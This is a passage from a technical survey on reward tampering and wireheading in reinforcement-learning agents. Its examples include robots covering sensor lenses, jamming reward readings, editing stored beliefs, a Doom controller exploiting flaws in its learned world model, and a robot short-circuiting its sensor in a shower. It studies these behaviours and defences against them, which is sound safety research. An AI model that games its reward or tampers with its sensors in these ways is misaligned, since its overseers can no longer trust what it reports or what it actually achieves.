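In both worlds the agent protects its sensor because it needs information to guess well. Hibbard notes that this reason can disappear in a deterministic world, where an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without further observation and so would place no extra value on it. He offers the two worlds only as examples and does not prove the result for any broad class of agents. Bayes' rule gives a more general argument.

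### Why a spoiled sensor gains nothing

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is its belief that the room is clean. Before it acts, it can calculate what that belief will be on average after the next reading. To do so it weights each possible new belief b′(s′) by the probability of the observation that would produce it. That probability cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, which leaves

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, b'(s') = \sum_o O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s) = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

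The last step works because the probabilities of the possible observations in any given state add up to one. The observation channel O therefore drops out, and the robot's average future belief is what it already predicts from the action's effect on the room, however good or bad the sensor is.

If the robot cleans, it will read "clean" with probability 0.76 and "dirty" with probability 0.24. These readings lead to beliefs of 0.947 and 0.333, whose average, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.8, the probability that cleaning works. If the robot covers the lens, its belief stays at 0, so it earns nothing, whereas covering earned an observed reward of 1 when the reward came straight from the sensor. The robot can raise its expected belief that the room is clean only by doing something that its model predicts will clean the room.

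A designer could have written these same beliefs out by hand as rewards. Amodei and colleagues rely on this conversion of a POMDP into a problem about beliefs when they say that a faithful reward over histories always exists, even if it is hard to use. A belief-based reward leaves the difficult work of forming the belief to the agent, which needs one anyway to plan.

By this argument, the robot gains nothing by spoiling its sensor, but it may not lose anything either. Once it has cleaned, its expected score is 0.8 whether it looks at the result or covers the lens. It has a reason to look only if the reading could change what it does next. Suppose it can clean a second time for a penalty of 0.2, and cleaning never dirties a clean room. After a "clean" reading, a second attempt would raise its belief that the room is clean by only 0.04, which is less than the penalty. After a "dirty" reading,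 a second attempt would raise that belief from 0.33 to 0.87, a gain of 0.33 after the penalty. The robot gets a "dirty" reading 24% of the time, so looking raises its expected score by 0.08. The same effect protects the sensors in Hibbard's two worlds.

The derivation averages beliefs, so it applies only to rewards that are linear in belief. If the robot instead receives 1 whenever its belief is at least 0.75, it does best to clean and then cover its lens. Its belief then stays at 0.8 and it is sure of the reward, which it would earn only 76% of the time if it looked. With a threshold of 0.9, it earns nothing unless it looks. Everitt and colleagues suggest something like this second design when they propose rewarding the agent only when it is clear that it has completed the task.

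### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's agent needs a designer who can describe what is valuable. Ordinary reinforcement learning is more convenient because a person only has to give rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep that convenience in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function.

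The set-up covers one action and one reward. The agent's action a leads to a state s. A person or program with the true utility function u* evaluates the state and gives an inner reward, ř = u*(s). The agent receives r = d_s(ř), where d_s is the sensor's effect on the reward in that state. An accurate sensor leaves the reward unchanged, and a sensor jammed at 1 turns every reward into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, gives the probability of each state after an action and of each received reward in a state. The second, C, gives the probability that each candidate utility function u is the true one. C takes rewards at face value, so when the agent receives r in state s, it rules out every function that would have given s a different score. The value of an action is

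$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

So far the agent is no better than an ordinary reward-maximiser. Every utility function consistent with a reward of r assigns the state a utility of r, so the expected utility always equals the reward. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth 1. Under both hypotheses, a neutral position is worth 0. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1, the only hypothesis consistent with the reward is that losing is worth 1, so the plan has a value of 1.

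To prevent this, they allow only actions for which the two sets of beliefs predict the same rewards. For every reward r and every state s that could follow the action, the agent must have

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

In the chess example, B predicts with certainty that the jammed sensor will show 1, while C gives a reward of 1 for losing a probability of only 1/3. The agent therefore can't choose that action. For the actions that remain, the average of its later beliefs about the utility function equals its present beliefs, and the value of an action becomes

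$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter adapted the principle from *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), in which Armstrong looks for agents that won't manipulate how they learn values. They compare it to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk, though seeing some should. Jamming the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

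The cleaning robot had this averaging property automatically because it used one coherent set of beliefs. Everitt and Hutter have to impose it because C treats rewards as genuine even when B can predict that they are fake. They also consider a single model that includes how sensors distort rewards. This model would probably solve the problem directly, but they fear that nobody could specify the distortion properly in most settings.

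With their condition, the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions or find the part of the agent's internal representation that records the state of its sensor. The program only has to compare two predictions. However, B and C must agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and to ensure this, the designer needs some states in which the sensor is known to be accurate.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states, which combined five situations in the world with four ways the sensor could behave. A reward-maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reward. The constrained agent worked out C from two states with working sensors, and under most settings the condition then restricted it to states with working sensors. The condition can still allow some jamming. In the neutral chess position, for instance, both hypotheses predict a reward of 0, so a sensor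 jammed at 0 satisfies the condition, although the agent has no incentive to jam it. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to many steps and how well it holds if B and C agree only approximately.

### The reward function and its input

The chess agent tampered with the signal on its way from the judge. For Everitt and colleagues, rewriting a reward function differs from feeding it false input mainly in how easily a designer can run tests. The function is usually a program, so the designer can test it on any input. The link between the world and the input is much harder to test, because that would mean trying out different worlds.

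They analyse both kinds of tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards, and even then the incentive may not exist. The diagram for input tampering has two such paths from the first action to the next reward. On one, the action changes the features of the world that matter for the task, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. On the other, the action changes the relationship between those features and the observation, which changes the reward without changing the features.

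In the grid version of the diamond example, the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with the pictures and then walking to the goal area, where diamonds count.

One solution is to compute the reward from the full history of actions and observations, because the history includes the taping. In a simple grid, the reward function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step to the right and then stops. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly, so a useful reward function has to recognise success however the agent achieves it.

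Alex Turner once made a stronger argument against rewards that grade only the current observation. Even an ideal judge could not correctly rate every image from the agent's camera, because a black image could come from a good world or a terrible one. If the agent is farsighted and sees only part of the world, there may be no way of rating images that makes most of the agent's optimal behaviour desirable, even if it cannot wirehead. A reward for blue pixels might lead it to look at blue objects or to show itself blue images for ever, depending on what else it can do.

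Turner later withdrew the argument because it assumes that a reward function states the agent's goal, which Turner disputed in 2022. That is a good objection when applied to trained policies. For a planner that maximises the ratings, many worlds can still produce the same image. The argument never applied to rewards that grade whole histories.

The second solution from Everitt and colleagues restates Hibbard's as a reward function that takes the agent's belief as its input. A belief summarizes the history, so it can't contain anything the history lacks, but it is more convenient and holds everything the agent uses to plan. Taping pictures to the lens can still affect the reward in this design, because observations still affect beliefs. The agent loses the incentive to do so only if its belief correctly discounts the pictures.

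### Finding the right variable

With a belief-based reward, designers have to specify which part of the agent's learned model represents, for example, a clean room. The parts of a learned model aren't labeled, so designers have to identify the right one by description, and the description may match nothing in the model or several things at once. Hibbard accepts that the agent will then either fail or keep learning to try to find a match. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work.

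Asking people to choose between outcomes may not reveal what they value. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't draw attention to it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally even though the genocide matters to them.

Rewards are similarly limited as evidence. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter consider the hypothesis that the true utility function simply assigns value to a high reading. This hypothesis fits every reward the agent could receive, genuine or fake, so no data can rule it out. The designer can give it a low prior weight, or allow only utility functions that ignore the condition of the sensor. The second option again requires knowing which part of the model represents the sensor.

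Recent work has made some progress on separating the variables a model learns. A joint-embedding predictive architecture is a network that learns to predict its own internal representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) sets out when such a network recovers the true variables of the world up to a linear transformation. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, point out that each learned variable may still be a mixture of several true ones. They describe a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If c and k are the positions of the cup and the knife, measured on a suitable scale, the network might learn (c + k)/√2 and (c − k)/√2. When the true variables are independent and follow the same bell curve, so do the mixtures, and the mixing can't be detected from their distribution.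 The model predicts just as well, but the robot can't adjust the cup's variable without also affecting the knife's.

Such mixing could bring tampering back. A single learned variable might combine how clean the room is with whether something covers the lens. If the designer attached the reward to that variable, the robot could raise its reward by covering the lens, even though its model was accurate.

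Zheng and colleagues prove that one can separate the variables by choosing the version of the model in which they affect the fewest parts of the observation. This recovers each true variable, apart from its sign and its place in the list, if no two variables affect exactly the same parts of the observation and their effects don't cancel out. Someone still has to identify which variable represents the dirt. The conditions also exclude the case where a picture is cut to hide only the floor from the cleaning robot, because the picture would affect the same pixels as dirt on the floor.

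A match that works for one model may fail for another. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is an open question whether two models that make identical predictions must have variables that translate into each other. The paper cites natural latents as a first set of conditions under which they must.

### When tampering looks like success

The averaging argument uses the agent's own model to predict the readings, so it covers only the tampering that the model represents as tampering. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, grants that the remedy needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in simpler ways first. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, is in more immediate danger from that mistake than from wireheading. The reply is fair for errors with quick and visible consequences,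 but a model can be very accurate about everything the sensors measure and still be wrong about what they don't measure.

Suppose the robot's model leaves out the effect of covering the lens, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the room is clean. With the lens covered, it reads "clean" every time and treats each reading as independent evidence. Its belief rises to 0.82, then 0.95, then 0.99, though the room is still dirty. A planner with this model would end up with the lens covered only by accident, because it wrongly expects its belief to stay at 0.5 on average. However, a training algorithm that used the belief as reward would reinforce covering the lens whenever the policy happened to try it. A trained policy is therefore safe only if the beliefs that produce its reward are correct, not just consistent with each other.

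A model that learns from experience could also learn, wrongly, that covering the lens cleans the room. While the picture stays in place, that explanation predicts the same readings as the true one. Everitt and colleagues observe that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. Their grid meets this condition because all the pictures fall off the lens when the agent tries to add a fifth. The agent then sees clearly again, so a good predictor has to keep track of the real diamonds. Permanent tampering is harder to handle because no later observation will contradict the wrong explanation, so the model has to get the right answer from its prior or from experience of similar cases.

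### Beliefs that the agent can edit

The agent also stores its belief in memory, and a capable agent might be able to edit that memory. Suppose the cleaning robot could record that the room is certainly clean without cleaning it. This plan earns 1 if the robot scores it by what it will believe afterwards, but 0 if the robot scores it by how clean it now expects the room to be. The two methods agree on average as long as the robot updates its beliefs correctly from what it observes, so the difference is easy to overlook. A planner can use the second method, but a training algorithm usually computes reward after the event, so it will reward the edited belief unless something protects the memory.

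Hibbard proves that an agent won't choose to alter its utility function if it judges the change by the function it has now. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or overwrite the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that also foresee the effects of modifying themselves. It adds that such an agent could still alter the percepts that feed its utility function, so the agent also needs a belief-based reward or something similar.

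The two protections can conflict because a world model should improve over time. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that stores 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a successor that stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that reads these numbers would reward the opposite behaviour after the update. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, even if the new one is better. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe an agent that plans as if its present model will choose all its future actions. This agent has no incentive to protect or change the model, as long as the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The designer can then retrain the model without resistance, but must check each time that the reward function still reads the right variable.

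*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* puts into practice the idea of judging changes by present values. When an agent has a new experience whose reward its reward model did not predict, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the standard algorithms learned to exploit planted faults, while agents with this filter did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward.

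The method needs some initial experience without hacking, or the agent would have no sound values to judge by. For the four gridworld tasks, the researchers collected this experience in versions without the exploit. For one of the four, the tomato-watering task, they also supplied the model for scoring the two copies, and in that model the bucket did not make dry tomatoes look watered. The agent therefore never had to work out that the bucket changed its view and left the tomatoes dry.

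## Agents that plan in a learned model of the world

A belief-based reward is only as good as the model that produces the belief, and in most agents that model is a neural network trained on limited experience. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state, observation and reward from the action and the current state (or something like a belief, if the state is hidden).

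Many agents also learn how to act by practising inside the model, on imagined sequences of events in which the model predicts the consequences of their actions. This reduces the need for real experience, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous to collect. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as the state of the art in model-based reinforcement learning. The reward often comes from a learned model too, which adds a second source of error, and Timor and colleagues derive how to divide a data budget between the two models.

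Even if the reward is exactly what the designer wants, the agent can learn behaviour that scores well in the model and badly in reality, because the model is wrong. This is called model exploitation.

### Monsters that never fire

The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a task from the video game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 games is more than 750.

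Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has three parts. One network compresses each video frame into 64 numbers. A second network, which has a memory, predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player is about to die. A controller with 1,088 weights uses the current 64 numbers and the contents of the predictor's memory to choose the player's move. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the two networks on 10,000 games of random play. They then replaced the game with the predictor and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the controller that survived longest in the simulation.

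In some games during early runs, the controller moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it fade away. No such move exists in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, classes this as exploiting a flaw in the environment rather than in the objective. The score still measured survival, but the simulation of the game was inaccurate.

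The controller could exploit the simulation partly because it could see the predictor's memory. In the real game, this memory is only the agent's summary of its past observations, but in the simulation it is the internal state of the game engine. During training, the controller could therefore search for moves that steered the engine. Ha and Schmidhuber add that such moves usually lead to situations far from the training data, where the predictor has had no chance to learn what really happens.

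"World Models" added randomness to the simulation to make its flaws harder for the controller to exploit. The predictor assigns probabilities to possible next frames, and the simulation draws one of them. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The paper trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
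|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At 0.10 this was mostly because monsters never fired in the simulation, so any controller survived and there was nothing to learn. A higher temperature brings the fireballs back. It also makes the next frame partly random, which defeats any trick that depends on steering the predictor precisely. At 1.15 the simulated game was harder than the real one, and players sometimes died in it for no visible reason. At 1.30 it was so hard that the controller learned less, although it played the real game more steadily.

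The simulated score falls steadily down the table, while the real score rises to a peak and then drops. A designer who relied only on the simulated score would have chosen the temperature with the lowest real score. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing all five in the real game, which the simulation was meant to replace.

### Rankings that reverse

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a more accurate model could rule out such failures altogether. Its definition concerns how policies compare with one another. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy π can expect in the real world, where T is the transition rule, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ for the same under the model's rule $\hat T$. The world and the model form an exploitable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

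$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

The formal definition of reward hacking also compares two rankings of policies, but those rankings come from two different rewards in the same world. When an agent plans in a learned model, a single reward ranks the policies both in the model and in the real world.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it is working. It can use a soft brush, which is harmless, or a stiff brush, which has a 1% chance per use of burning out the motor, after which the robot earns nothing. The robot's model swaps the two brushes but is otherwise perfect, so none of its predictions is off by more than one percentage point. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.99, so the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps.

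| Policy | Value in the world | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the soft brush | 100 | 50.25 |
| Always use the stiff brush | 50.25 | 100 |

The lower figure is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99). A robot that plans with this model picks the stiff brush and loses about half the reward it could have had, because an error of one percentage point recurs at every step.

The theorems set aside two harmless cases, where all policies have the same value in either the world or the model, or where the policies' ranking is identical in both. The question is whether any other pair of world and model avoids a reversal.

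If policies may change their behaviour over time, a learned model cannot rank them differently from the world without reversing the order of some pair, unless the model or the world values all policies equally. Without a reversal, the two rankings could differ only where one has a tie that the other breaks, and mixing policies turns such a tie into a reversal. Suppose the model values policies A and B at 10 each, while in the world A is worth 10 and B only 6. The model values a third policy, C, at 12, but it is worth 2 in the world. An agent that follows C with probability 0.1 and B otherwise has a value of 10.2 in the model and 5.6 in the world, so it beats A in the model and loses to A in the world. If the model values no policy above 10, mixing into A a small probability of a policy that the model values below 10 also produces a reversal, this time between the mixture and B.

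Most trained policies are stationary, meaning that they depend on the current state but not on the time. This argument fails for them, because averaging the action probabilities of two stationary policies does not average their values. The paper's proof instead uses small adjustments to a policy. For any policy, one direction of adjustment raises its value fastest in the world, and one raises it fastest in the model. If these directions differ, some small step raises the policy's value in the world and lowers it in the model, or vice versa, so the policies before and after that step form a reversal. If the directions agree throughout a region, they must agree everywhere, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines the rest. The world and the model then rank all policies identically, which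 is one of the harmless cases.

The result holds for any set of policies that contains some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies therefore does not avoid it.

A designer might restrict the agent to a finite list of policies, which works for rewards in a limited sense. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that on a finite list, apart from degenerate cases, every reward has a stand-in that ranks the policies somewhat differently but never reverses a pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that models have no such guarantee. The counterexample has three policies, which earn reward in both of two states, in only one state, and in neither. It is a mild case because every possible model ranks these policies correctly, so none is dangerous, but none gives a different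 ranking either. It is not yet known which finite lists allow a model that is safe but ranks the policies differently.

### Bad models and bad rewards

The paper also proves that one can recast every case of model exploitation as reward hacking. The proof starts with two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. It counts how often each policy takes each action in each state in the real world, with later occurrences discounted. It then defines a new reward for each state and action as the count for the policy that the model ranks higher, minus the count for the other. By construction, this new reward favours the policy that the model ranks higher, even in the real world, while the original reward still favours the other.

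For the robot, the recipe produces a reward that subtracts 100 for each use of the soft brush and adds about 50 for each attempt to use the stiff one, whether or not the motor still works. No designer would write such a reward. The reduction formally links the two failures, but methods for finding faulty rewards may not find faulty models.

A wrong reward can do damage that no wrong model could. Suppose the designer wants the robot to use the soft brush, but the observed reward is given for each use of the stiff one. The robot then ranks a policy that always picks the stiff brush above one that always picks the soft brush. If the reward had correctly been given for using the soft brush, no false belief about motors or dust could have reversed the correct ranking, because the score would not depend on the consequences of an action.

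These theorems prove that a reversal exists, not that an agent will find a harmful one. The two policies may both be poor, or may differ too little for the choice between them to matter. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and an agent that sees the state. One can rewrite a POMDP as a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs, but beliefs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many of these states. The paper leaves relaxing both assumptions to future work.

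The condition about small adjustments also excludes many practical agents. The Doom controller's 1,088 weights cannot adjust its behaviour independently in every state of the game, so its set of possible policies does not meet the condition, but the controller still exploited its model.

### How far ahead a model is safe

Since some reversal is nearly always possible, the paper asks how large it can be. Suppose the designer will accept reversals of up to ε, so that a pair of policies counts as a problem only if the world prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the model's worst error, meaning the most by which it misstates the probability of any set of outcomes, in any state and for any action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

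$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

A reversal of this size requires the model to overestimate one policy's value and underestimate the other's by more than 2ε in total, so its error on at least one of them must exceed ε. A known bound limits how far an error of δ per step can distort a policy's value over a given horizon. The safe horizon is the length at which that bound reaches ε.

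For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with a worst error of 1% is safe for 11 steps, and one with a worst error of 0.01% is safe for 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long. The robot with two brushes is an example of the paper's worst case, which proves that the formula cannot be improved in general. At a horizon of 11, the robot's two policies are worth exactly 11 and 10.

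For many models, the formula gives a bound far above the largest reversal that actually occurs. The paper gives two small examples with an effective horizon of 10, in which the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

A short horizon limits the size of a reversal measured over that horizon, but it doesn't correct the model. A robot that plans with an effective horizon of 11 steps still prefers the stiff brush, and over that horizon it gives up only 1 point out of 11. If it makes the same choice each time it replans, the motor will last for 100 uses on average, and a designer who cares about an effective horizon of 100 steps will still lose about half the value.

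Replanning helps with errors that become visible in time to correct. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) built a planner for simulated robots that takes five action sequences proposed by a trained policy and adjusts each in the direction that raises its predicted return. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. In most of their experiments, it plans three steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate the return after that.

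Spieler and Behnke checked for model exploitation on one task, in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing itself upright. They tested a version built on Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined experience, and it plans 15 steps ahead. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the gap between predicted and actual returns was small. They attribute this to the short horizon and constant replanning. It probably also helped that the model kept learning from the agent's own experience throughout training, so errors that inflated the predicted returns could be discovered.

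This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The agent averaged only 147 out of 1,000 on that task, so the model was correctly predicting a poor result. In other tests, looking further ahead sometimes lowered the score, which Spieler and Behnke think may be due to errors in the model.

Another common precaution is to train several networks and avoid plans on which their predictions disagree, since disagreement suggests a lack of data. Most versions of Dream-MPC do this with their value estimates, with mixed results. Removing the penalty for disagreement from the finished planner lowered the score slightly on three of four tasks and raised it on the other. When Spieler and Behnke added the same penalty to an existing planner, its average score on a set of humanoid-robot tasks fell from 761 to 166, mostly because of one reaching task. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake,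 which this method cannot detect.

### Finding the flaws in practice

Some tasks require an agent to learn from much longer imagined episodes. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy entirely on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps in a learned model of a battle game, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Kieto used real games against a fixed opponent to test the policy's progress and collect data for the model.

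Without further safeguards, training repeatedly went wrong. In two runs, the policy climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. None of the quantities that Kieto tracked inside the simulation was useful for predicting these drops. In the run that Kieto analysed, the correlation between simulated reward and real wins was only 0.23. Kills and deaths in real games had correlations with wins of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The simulation gave too much reward for gaining experience safely and penalised deaths, so avoiding danger scored well there.

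The model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on games like those in its original training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games. Hibbard had argued that agents with inaccurate models would fail in simpler ways before they deceived themselves about reward. This model was good enough to train a policy that won half its games, but further training led the policy into situations where the model's errors did damage.

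Kieto's remedy was mainly to keep retraining the model on the policy's newest real games, so that the model improved in the situations the policy reached, and to penalise the policy for straying from whichever earlier version had done best in real games. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 new games, compared with 33.7% before these changes. With the policy's training held fixed, switching to the retrained model accounted for 9.2 percentage points. All the wins came from one side of the map, but the opponent never wins from the other side either, even against itself.

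The model's weaknesses also affected how the policy played. The model represented towers and lanes well but reproduced only 17% of real stuns, and the policy won by taking towers while rarely fighting as a group. The whole process used about 46,000 real games, most of them to decide which versions to keep.

A designer who cannot collect more real data needs another way to correct the model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), by three of the researchers who proved the exploitability theorems, suggests asking people. It observes that anyone can see something is wrong when an object passes through a wall, even if they could not demonstrate the task. The method shows people two imagined events and asks which is more realistic. The wording matters because someone asked which event is better for solving a maze might choose the shortcut through the wall and reinforce the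 error.

If ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an event σ, the method treats the chance that a person will find σ₀ more realistic than σ₁ as

$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Training then raises the probability that the model gives to the events people choose. Each answer carries little information, so a model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 observed events. RENEW therefore starts with a model already trained on data, trains three copies, and concentrates its questions where the copies disagree.

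With 1,600 answers, RENEW raised the accuracy of predictions in a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In a 20-by-20 maze, it raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for evenly spread questions. In a separate test on a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread questions made it worse.

The answers came from a program that knew the true rules, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people, who make mistakes and get tired. Higher accuracy also gives less protection than it seems to, because a single gap wrongly predicted in a wall can mislead a planner looking for the shortest route. Every move in a maze has a single outcome, so one confidently wrong prediction is enough to bring the worst error δ close to 1, which shrinks the safe horizon to about 1 + ε.

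## Agents whose reward readings may be false or missing

An agent can find errors in its world model by acting and checking whether its predictions come true. Kieto could tell how badly a simulated battle game misled the policy because the number of real wins was known for certain. An agent whose reward readings are wrong has nothing as reliable to compare them with, because the readings are its only information about what counts as success.

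*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The paper shows that, without further assumptions, an agent can't work out from experience that such a reading is false.

### Corruption that depends on the state

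Their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition rule. Each state s has an intended reward R*(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C then turns the intended reward into the observed one, and it can do so differently in each state:

$$R(s) = C_s(R^*(s))$$

The corruption function C turns every intended reward into 1 when the robot is in the shower, and leaves the reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. The robot always knows which state it is in, so its problem is easier than a POMDP in that respect. It sees the observed reward R(s), but it doesn't know the intended reward function R* or C.

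The model also covers cases where no sensor is broken. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and lost every race. The score counter worked as programmed, but in the model, the loop is a set of states where the observed reward is far above the intended reward.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less intended reward a policy collects than the best policy for someone who knows exactly which world it is in. If G(μ, π) is the total intended reward that policy π can expect over t steps in world μ, then

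$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G(\mu,\pi') - G(\mu,\pi).$$

The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret in any world that the agent might be in.

### Every world has a mirror image

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the agent can't rule out any intended reward function or any corruption function. Under these conditions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

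1. Take any world μ and construct its mirror image μ⁻. A state worth x in μ is worth 1 − x in μ⁻. The corruption function changes to compensate, so that it gives the same reading for 1 − x as the old one gave for x.
2. The agent therefore observes exactly the same states and rewards in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way in both.
3. At every step, the intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If a policy earns G in μ over t steps, it earns t − G in μ⁻.
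4. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in μ, and m the least. The regret in μ is M − G. The most that any policy can earn in μ⁻ is t − m, so the regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of that.

The worst policy's regret is the largest gap M − m across all worlds, so choosing the world with that gap completes the proof.

Suppose the robot can spend each of 100 steps either baking in the kitchen, where the sensor reads 0.8, or standing in the shower, where it reads 1. In the first world, the kitchen reading is right, so baking is worth 0.8, and the shower is worth 0. In the mirror world, the kitchen sensor reverses the reward, so baking is worth 0.2, and the shower is worth 1.

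| Policy | Intended reward in the first world | Intended reward in the mirror world | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bake | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Always stand in the shower | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Toss a coin at the start and stick to the result | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The best policy earns 80 in the first world and 100 in the mirror world. If these are the only two possible worlds, no policy beats the coin toss in the worst case. Reacting to the readings doesn't help, because they are the same in both worlds.

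Chance also helps less when there are more rooms. Suppose only one of 25 rooms is worth anything, and the sensor gives the same reading in all of them. Whatever the robot does, it spends 4% of its time or less in at least one room, and that could be the valuable one.

People find the first world far more plausible because they know about water and electronics. The robot doesn't know about them unless somebody supplies that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues accept that the theorem isn't surprising, because a designer who allows every corruption function assumes no relation between observed and intended reward. They take the theorem as a reason to state exactly how the two are related.

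### Why allowing for corruption is not enough

They then make the problem much easier, with four assumptions:

- The designer may have made certain states safe, so that the readings there are always right. The laboratory where the robot was built might be one.
- At most q of the other states, which they call risky, give false readings.
- The agent can travel from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes.
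- Good states are common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have an intended reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more.

A negative result is stronger if it holds even when the agent can stay wherever it likes, which few real tasks allow. Everitt and colleagues didn't assume that every reading is roughly right, because all their examples violate that assumption. In the shower example, the reward reading is 1 but the true reward is 0.

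They consider two idealised agents. The first maximises expected observed reward. The second allows for corrupt readings. It starts with a probability for each possible world, treats its readings as evidence, and maximises expected intended reward. Like Everitt and Hutter's chess agent, it does not treat a high reading as a goal in itself.

Both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. By the theorem, for any q greater than 1 and any number n of risky states that is at least q, there is a set of worlds that meets all four assumptions and gives both agents a worst-case average regret that approaches 1 − 1/n per step. The result for the second agent also requires that, in at least one of these worlds, the agent prefers a single state once it has seen every reading. This is true for almost any choice of prior probabilities.

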